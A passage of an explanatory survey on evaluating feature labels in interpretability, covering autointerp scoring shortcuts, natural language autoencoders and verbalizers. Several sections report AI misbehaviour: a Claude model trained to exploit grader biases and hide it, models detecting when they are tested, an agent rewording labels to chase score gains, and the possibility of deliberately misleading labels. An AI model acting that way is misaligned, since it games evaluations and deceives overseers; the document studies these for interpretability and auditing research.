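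Suppose a feature is active on four tokens in every activating passage, with strengths 10, 4, 2 and 1. The program marks only the tokens with strengths 10 and 4, but it marks four tokens in each non-activating passage. Someone who notices the difference in the number of marks can sort every item correctly without knowing the label. In the stored runs, activating items had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating items had 3.6.

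The counting rule had an advantage over the language models because Chen built into it the number of marks that non-activating items carry. A second rule, which doesn't use that number and accepts every item with fewer marks than the run's maximum, still reached 0.905. Chen devised this rule after looking at the data, so he tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it reached 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a much smaller set of 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the original rule again clearly outperformed the language models, but the result for the second rule was inconclusive.

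Other pipelines have similar problems. The program that builds Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts takes 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91% of them. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives a simulation score of 0.73. In the data from Bills and colleagues, each neuron's five top-activating passages come first in the file. Predicting activity on those five and nowhere else scores 0.23, while GPT-4, which wasn't given the order, scored 0.16. In its default mode, the current version of Delphi marks the same position in every non-activating passage, and a rule that checks only this position reaches 0.978.

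The language models did not necessarily use this cue. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that non-activating passages carried the same patterns of marks as activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, as expected. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, run locally on both the old and new items, changed by only 0.001, so its original score had apparently come from the text and the label.

The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear. The model accepted activating items 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, so it may have responded to the position. Those items could also be harder, although Llama did almost as well on them as on the others. Google has since retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not repeat the scoring.

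### When a score counts as evidence

Chen proposes a rule for deciding when a score says something about a label. First find *S*, the best score that any of a chosen set of rules achieves on the same items without seeing the label or the text. The score then counts as evidence only if

score with the real label > *S*, and score with a shuffled label ≤ *S*

where a shuffled label is one that belongs to another feature. The stored fuzzing runs fail the first condition, since 0.838 is less than 0.969. This doesn't make the labels wrong. It means that the score alone can't show they are right, because a method that knows nothing about the labels does better.

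However, a scorer can do much better with real labels than with shuffled ones. For 49 GPT-2 features, Chen cut new passages at random positions so that the peak activation no longer fell in a predictable place. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. In simulation, its predicted activations had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual ones when it was given the real labels, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. The best rule that always picks the same position got 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These are correlations, so they can't be compared with the fuzzing accuracies above. A correlation of 0.331 is modest, corresponding to roughly a tenth of the variance in activation, but the labels clearly contain information about when the features activate.

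Chen also tested whether the cues change the ranking of features. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the new passages ranked the 49 features similarly (rank correlation 0.73), and the test did not show that the cues had reordered them. Chen then planted a cue to see whether the test would detect its effect. The cue raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so it is still unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering. Chen does not claim that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

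The shuffled-label condition is easy to add to any study because it only takes another run of the scorer. Paulo and colleagues came close to it with random labels, which scored 0.51. If their scorer had only counted marks, it would have scored well with those labels too. They did not report what the best rule without a label would have scored on their items, so the other comparison is missing. Even a score that meets both conditions is evidence only about the label, not about whether the SAE has found something the subject model learned, since SAEs on untrained networks can score close to those on trained ones.

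### Finding out what is wrong with a label

A researcher can't tell from a low score whether to rewrite the label or give up on the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with four measures, each of which can be low for a different reason.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough that text written to fit it activates the feature. A language model writes passages that fit the label, and the researcher compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random text from a corpus. If *g* is the probability that a fitting passage activates the feature more strongly than a random one, clarity is |2*g* − 1|. For example, *g* = 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8, and *g* = 0.5 gives 0.

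Responsiveness applies the same formula to real text. A language model rates passages from a corpus as fitting the label clearly, partly or not at all. The program drops the partial cases and compares activations on the other two groups.

Purity uses the same rated passages to measure whether text that doesn't fit the label also activates the feature strongly. The program sorts the passages by activation and computes the average precision, which is high when the passages with the strongest activations fit the label.

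Faithfulness concerns the output claim. The program multiplies the feature's activation by various factors while the subject model writes, and a language model judges which of the resulting texts contain the concept. With *R₀* as the share of such texts when the feature is switched off and *R* as the highest share at any other setting, the formula is

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

with a minimum of zero. If the share rises from 10% to 55%, faithfulness is 0.5.

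One example is a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but was labeled only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, because the passages that activate the feature do contain the word. Clarity was low, because a language model given the label "belt" writes about clothing, and those passages don't activate the feature. The remedy is a better label. A detection test with random non-activating passages would probably have given "belt" a good score, because few random passages contain the word.

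Another feature's label captured its main concept, but purity was low because the feature also activated on unrelated text. Rewriting the label helps less here unless the new one lists everything the feature responds to. A third label was too broad, so both responsiveness and purity were low.

Puri and colleagues also checked whether a high simulation score predicts good results on their measures. Among the labels of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Choosing features by simulation score can therefore favour ones that respond to several unrelated things.

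All four measures use a language model as a writer or a judge, and in most of the experiments it was GPT-4o mini. Its ratings agreed with those of the larger GPT-4o in 89% of cases overall, but in only 45% of the cases that GPT-4o rated as partial. Leaving out the partial cases reduces this problem, but agreement between two OpenAI models is not an independent check. Purity was also among the scores that changed most between draws for van der Ben and colleagues, so one low purity score is a poor reason to reject a feature.

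### Labels written by people

If these scores measure how good a label is, careful labels by experts should score well. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways of labelling 27 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. Delphi labelled each feature from excerpts that activated it. An agent (a language model with tools) could write its own test sentences, steer Gemma and revise its label. Interpretability researchers investigated the features on Neuronpedia with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels for both Delphi and the agent, and also did the scoring.

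| Score | Researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares 58% for the researchers with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages over all three tests. But the researchers still did much worse on detection alone.

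The individual labels suggest a reason. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The researchers wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their label scored 59%. For another feature, the researchers described its effect on the output, writing that it anticipates a next token related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. A third label by the researchers scored 30.5%, well below chance, although it had been accurate when they tested it by hand.

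Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the researchers' labels were better but scored lower because they were detailed. Weak activations make up more than 98% of a feature's activity and are messier than the strongest ones, so a label that covers them needs qualifications, which the scorer seems to handle badly. The embedding scores fit this explanation, because the researchers' labels did almost as well as the others in a test that doesn't require following instructions in the label. In that test, a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors and compares them.

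The researchers' labels may also have been less accurate. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote the criteria by which they judge those labels to be better, and 27 features from one SAE is a small sample. They describe the result as weak evidence that the messiness of the features limits how high scores can go, whatever the labelling method. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the only systematic measurement came from the scorer whose judgment is in doubt. Having people apply all three sets of labels to the same passages would help.

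Labels don't score lower just because people wrote them. When people labelled 100 features for Paulo and colleagues, their labels had a median of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, level with those of Llama 3.1 70B. In simulation, the human labels scored higher, 0.36 against 0.29. So the low scores on Gemma 2 2B may come more from the labels' long, qualified style, or from using Haiku as the scorer.

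On one feature, the agent tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed what a feature does to the output, because that kind of information doesn't raise the scores. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. When labels are chosen by their score, the score is no longer an independent check on them.

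Parkhamchuk and Payne had also reviewed Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of the same SAE by hand, and 19 failed their criteria. Seven covered the wrong range of text, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were false, and three were too wordy or unclear to be useful. Labels can evidently have a good average score even when a careful reader would reject many of them.

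### Errors that an explainer and a scorer share

In many studies, the same model writes the labels and scores them. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for both, and Parkhamchuk and Payne used Haiku. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and are likely to share some tendencies and blind spots.

Comparing a label with the feature's real activations catches many errors that the labeling and scoring models share, such as both treating a feature as being about cooking when it stays inactive on recipes. A shared error is more likely to go undetected when both models interpret a vague label in the same way. This could happen because, as Puri and colleagues note, a language model may label a feature that activates on a concept in English with only the concept, but mention the language if the feature activates on the same concept in another language.

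Suppose a feature activates only on English legal text, and the explainer labels it "legal terms". If the scorer applies that label only to English text, it may correctly predict that the feature activates on English legal passages and not on a German contract, and so give the label a high score. A person who reads "legal terms" would expect the feature to activate on the German contract too, so the label would mislead them despite its high score.

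A weakness shared by the explainer and the scorer can also hide a correct label. One of the two false labels in the review of 50 features described a feature as responding to short pieces of words, when it responds to tokens that end in "u". An explainer that struggles with spelling, as GPT-3.5 did in Huang and colleagues' audit, is unlikely to propose the right label. If someone else proposes it, a scorer with the same weakness may fail to apply it and therefore give it a low score.

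An explainer could also write misleading labels on purpose, and a scorer built on a similar model might be less likely to notice.

Using a scorer from another company is a sensible precaution, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that their scores are right, because they might make the same mistakes. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels. Comparing against shuffled labels doesn't rule out shared mistakes, since a label that both models misread in the same way will still outscore one from an unrelated feature. Intruder detection leaves out the label and asks the judge to spot the passage that doesn't belong with the others. This removes the risk of misreading the label but no longer tests the label itself.

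## Models that describe their own activations

A verbalizer receives the activation itself, unlike an autointerp explainer, but people can't read the activation to check the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) proposed a built-in check in which a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain information about that particular activation, though it could still be false.

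### From an activation to text and back

The two models together form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, with NLAs for three Claude models, and released others for open models. One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the subject model on ordinary text and record the activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
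2. Put this activation into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the subject model, writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Give only these passages to the reconstructor, another copy of the subject model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It outputs a vector.
4. Compare this vector with the original. Adjust the reconstructor to bring the two closer, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a close copy.

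Training minimises the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's text, and *R(z)* is the reconstructor's copy. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose that guessing *h̄* every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect copy would give 1. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

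The verbalizer and reconstructor can't start this training as plain copies of the subject model, because a verbalizer that hasn't been trained on prompts containing activations writes nonsense. Both therefore get a warm start using text from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets and guesses which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from Claude.

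### Why a close copy doesn't make the text true

Neither formula includes the text that the subject model was reading, so neither measures whether *z* is true of that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require *z* to be readable or related in meaning to *h*. If a verbalizer wrote "French" for German text and "German" for French text, and its reconstructor had learned to swap the words back, the loss and the FVE would be the same as for a pair that used the correct words, but every reader would be misled. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no score can guarantee what a reader will learn.

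Private codes of this kind have appeared in small experiments. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), pairs of toy models described stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. An independent reconstructor that had no earlier exposure to the pair's output hardly used this wording, although it still relied on the true claims.

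The larger NLAs show less sign of codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï tried a reconstructor from a different NLA family on two released NLAs. This reconstructor did as well as the original for Qwen2.5-7B but somewhat worse for Gemma 3 12B.

A description can also be wrong without using a code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, someone told to find "the house next to the bakery" may reach the right house even if the shop is a pharmacy.

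Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA supports this argument. He changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction held up when he paraphrased the description and got much worse when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of the description and very little on its details.

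The loss can even fail to reward a true and informative claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. A description that rules out up and down halves the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise, so ruling out up and down helps. On three open models, this slowed the growth of unsupported claims during training, although it still rewards text for predicting the activation rather than for being true.

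### How much of the text is false

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because the input is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and compare each with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA reported a mention of the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage didn't name.

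They also looked for signs that could help a reader pick out the true claims. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, the effect on reconstruction was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat with further training, even though true claims help the reconstructor more. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or didn't support 76 to 93% of the claims. An unsupported claim isn't always false, since a claim about what the model expects next may have no counterpart in the text.

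Yet these descriptions are informative. A language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. For one source sentence that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description showed that the sentence reveals a real name but gave the wrong ones, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell".

Denamganaï tested how well the NLA's descriptions help a reader choose between similar accounts of a conversation. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Another model then ranked them using the evidence it was given. A score of 0% meant it ranked no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% meant it ranked perfectly. With the NLA's descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript, it scored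 92 to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account belonged to.

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify in the text and penalised those it could refute. This substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims. However, it gives up on descriptions that need no outside check, since another model now judges what is true. That model can't judge claims about the subject model's unspoken reasoning.

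### Starting from false descriptions

Claude's guesses from the warm start may still influence a finished NLA. In August 2026, researchers changed those guesses and trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. In one run, they added the same sentence to every guess, calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because the descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor. In another run, Claude used metaphors that expressed a love of Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of the descriptions still mentioned the city.

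Training was much worse at removing falsehoods. In the main experiment, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. For a notice about a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it placed the origin of the craft in Portuguese fishing villages of the 14th century. The researchers called a statement "plausible" if it was true of the source text:

| | Normal start | False start |
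|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal NLA's statements also became less truthful as its reconstruction improved.

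The researchers suggest two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a few true words. This has some direct support. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude invents one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about court rulings, the reconstructor can infer the topic from the falsehood.

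The Qwen experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 training documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were true more often, with 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details judged correct. Its FVE was only 0.61, so comparing the two studies also gives no reason to treat FVE as a measure of truth. Claude Opus 4.8 judged plausibility in the Qwen experiment. A different judge might have given different percentages, but would be unlikely to remove the tenfold gap between the two NLAs.

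### Checks from outside the loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other methods. Their first test used a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting vectors, and added it to the model's activation at the line break.

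The edit worked about half the time. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house", sometimes in odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the entire activation with the reconstructor's version of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

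A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering the model with the difference between the two versions, made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not mention any number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit just as a belief would.

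The check that depended least on a model's judgment came from the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the researchers searched the NLA's descriptions for names of languages. The language of the eventual answer appeared long before the model used it, while other foreign languages were rarely mentioned. The researchers suspected that the model had trained on prompts that were translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language. They later found such examples, which people can inspect without trusting the verbalizer. This case shows that the descriptions can lead to a real cause, but not how often they fail to do so.

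In the third check, the researchers looked for signs that Claude recognises when it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, used a language model to grade the descriptions, and flagged the transcript if any description showed such signs. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% on real use of claude.ai. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing changed the rate in the expected direction.

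These results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that the difference is a belief. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. Some of the flagged descriptions, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", fit this reading. A model could detect the format of a programming problem without representing that anyone is testing its behaviour.

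An experiment with a known answer gives firmer evidence that NLAs can be useful. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An auditing agent with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, agents succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. A Claude model graded the agents' reports, but it compared them with a motive that the researchers had trained into the model.

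### What the activation adds to the input text

Even a true description may contain only what a reader could have got from the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using two methods that came before NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without special training, and LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations. The questions concerned facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. As a baseline, the same kind of model answered from the input text alone.

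On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline did best. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on this recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the questions. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the subject model beyond the text that model was given.

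For a stricter test, the researchers invented people and trained only the subject model on their biographies, so the verbalizer could get the facts about them only from the activations. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when a person's attributes fitted the stereotypes of their name, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes. With entirely made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question. In the reverse test, only the verbalizer was trained on the made-up people. It still gave some of the right answers, which must have come from its own training.

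The zeros don't prove that the verbalizers ignored available information, because the activations came from the first half of the network, where the facts may have been hard to read. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple probe trained on the activations also got only 18 to 38% right. But the reverse test does show that a verbalizer can attribute its own knowledge to the subject model.

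NLAs do better on one version of this question. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. The correct answers came from the text collections' records, not from a model. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had but didn't report when asked. But this information was also in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

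The use claim has weaker support. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, then checked the predictions by running each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The agent's predictions were no better with an NLA or labelled SAE features than with the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

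### Labels for single features

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a verbalizer to label single features instead of describing whole activations. They add a feature's decoder direction *d* to the vectors at several positions in a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n d / ‖d‖

Here *n* is the average length of the vectors at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. The layers after this point learn to produce the feature's label. The verbalizer takes no excerpts as input, so once trained it can label a new feature without searching a corpus.

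However, it learns from Neuronpedia's autointerp labels. A language model first removed the less convincing ones, leaving 48,000 to train the best version, which is based on Gemma 3 27B. Another language model then judged whether each new label agreed with the Neuronpedia label for the same feature. Agreement was 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% on three test sets, compared with 1 to 3% before training. For the smallest model, agreement never exceeded 11% in the last layer tested. All three test sets were filtered for quality, so agreement on ordinary features is probably lower.

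These percentages measure agreement with labels that may be wrong. If Neuronpedia labels a feature "legal terms" when it activates only on English legal text, a verbalizer that repeats the mistake gets full credit. A verbalizer can also lose credit for a correct description. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer wrote "forever", the token that activates the feature most strongly in every example. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't establish correctness and that the verbalizer may inherit errors from its training labels. Its descriptions still need to be tested against the feature's real activations, for example with the input score in *SAEExplainer*.

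Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to label its own SAE features. To check whether the model was just repeating its training labels, they compared it with a rule that copies the label of the most similar training feature. The model's labels scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to Neuronpedia's labels, and the copied labels scored 58.5. Activations simulated from the model's labels matched the real ones about as well as those simulated from Neuronpedia's labels, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.43. The correlation for the copied labels was 0.34.

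They also tested whether a model explains its own features better than other models do. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way to label Llama 3.1 8B's features, scored 70.3. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B did on its own features. The advantage seems to come from similar activations, which closely related models share, rather than from access that only the model itself has.

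An NLA can also supply the evidence for an ordinary autointerp label. A trial on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B compared two sets of labels, both written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the first set, Sonnet 4.5 saw each feature's five top-activating examples. For the second, it saw only an NLA's descriptions of the activation at the peak of each of those examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the labels by detection and fuzzing, and both sets scored close to chance.

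The trial can't show that the two methods perform equally well, because it split the examples poorly. The labels came from the five strongest examples, and the tests used the sixth to fifteenth. For one feature, the top three examples were about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website. The fourth seemed to come from a shop selling honey, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. The label based on excerpts named Redbubble and the one based on NLA text described online shopping in general, so neither was likely to do well on the later examples. The researcher who ran the trial later judged the split inadequate. A fairer comparison would draw examples for writing and testing labels from the same range of activation strengths, and would use more than five to write each label.

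## Reading where and how strongly a feature activates

In the trial on Gemma 3 27B, a language model's labels based on a feature's five strongest examples did little better than chance on the next ten. A person who reads the same five examples can make the same mistake, so a human reader needs a better sample of the activation map, the record of which tokens activate the feature and how strongly.

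A careful reading has five steps:

1. Sample passages from the whole range of activation strengths, such as ten from each tenth of the distribution.
2. Add near misses, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.
3. Do the same with a second corpus of a different kind.
4. Form a label from some of the passages, and write down what it predicts for the others before looking at them.
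5. Change one property of an input at a time, such as a word, its spelling or the language, and record what happens to the activation.

A person can do all of this without a language model, though researchers often use one to find or write the passages. These steps test only the input claim. The first four show what the activation correlates with. The fifth can show what in the input causes the activation, but not whether any later layer uses it.

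### Weak activations can have a different meaning

The examples that activate a feature most strongly show only a very small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier, ResNet-50, one at a time and measured how this changed the classifier's accuracy and loss on each test image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%. One neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who looked only at its top 15 images would miss its response to the animals.

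What an SAE feature activates on can also vary with activation strength. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations are about nuclear weapons. At lower strengths, it activates on troops sent to Afghanistan, an attack reported by Israeli media and a threat from Pakistan. The label "nuclear weapons" describes the strongest activations well, but "international conflict" fits more of the full range.

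Paulo and colleagues therefore test labels on ten passages from each tenth of a feature's activations. As activations get weaker, labels written from the strongest examples lose accuracy faster than labels written from the whole range. A test that used only strong activations would miss this difference. Dividing the range into tenths also avoids relying on raw activation values, whose scale varies from model to model. For example, van der Ben and colleagues required a peak of 0.1 in Pythia-160M and 100 in Apertus-8B to count a feature as active.

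If no single description fits the whole range, the label can state the range it covers, for example "nuclear weapons, at high activations only".

### The interpretability illusion

A pattern in the top examples can also come from the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top examples from the website Quora were questions about what a song means. The top examples from Wikipedia described events introduced by a date, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top examples from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

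To find out how common this was, the researchers used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random-sentence sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the corpora.

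The corpora partly explain this. Each covers a narrow slice of the language, so the sentences at the far end of a direction in one corpus have little in common with those in another. Within a corpus, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The annotators also contributed, since in another 38% of the random sets only one of the two saw a pattern. Their disagreement is a good reason to write down a prediction before looking at the test passages.

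Some patterns persisted when the corpus changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, but only 1.9% in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce.

These percentages don't carry over to SAE features. The experiment used one value per neuron for a whole sentence, and BERT's neurons have some value for every sentence, while an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text. But a corpus of Quora questions would be just as narrow a sample for studying an SAE feature, and van der Ben and colleagues found that autointerp scores also depend heavily on the corpus.

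### When a fitting passage does not activate the feature

Even a well-chosen sample of activating passages can't show where a feature stays inactive although its label fits. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature.

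In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an autointerp score of at least 0.9. Most of these also did well on the new texts, but 82 activated on half of the texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The tested features were probably easier than average, because the researchers had dropped nearly 80% of their original sample for being too rare or for often failing to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

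To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared them with real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

Absorption is one known reason a feature fails to activate on text that fits its meaning. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because the SAE also has an algebra feature, and the penalty on total activation favours using one feature instead of two. Larger dictionaries have more of these specialised features, and Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries responded less reliably on average.

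A person can look for such cases with an ordinary text search. For a feature labelled "coffee", they would search a corpus for the word and read the occurrences where the activation is zero. A good label should help to explain why the feature is inactive there. *SAEExplainer* reports a test in which three people received labels for 50 features, each with two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature. With the best set of labels, they picked the right text for 43.67 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

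### Changing one property at a time

Passages of natural text differ in many ways at once. Worked-out reasoning, for example, differs from a web page in vocabulary and layout as well as logic, so a feature that activates differently on the two might be responding to any of these. Researchers can separate these properties by editing a passage and running it through the subject model again.

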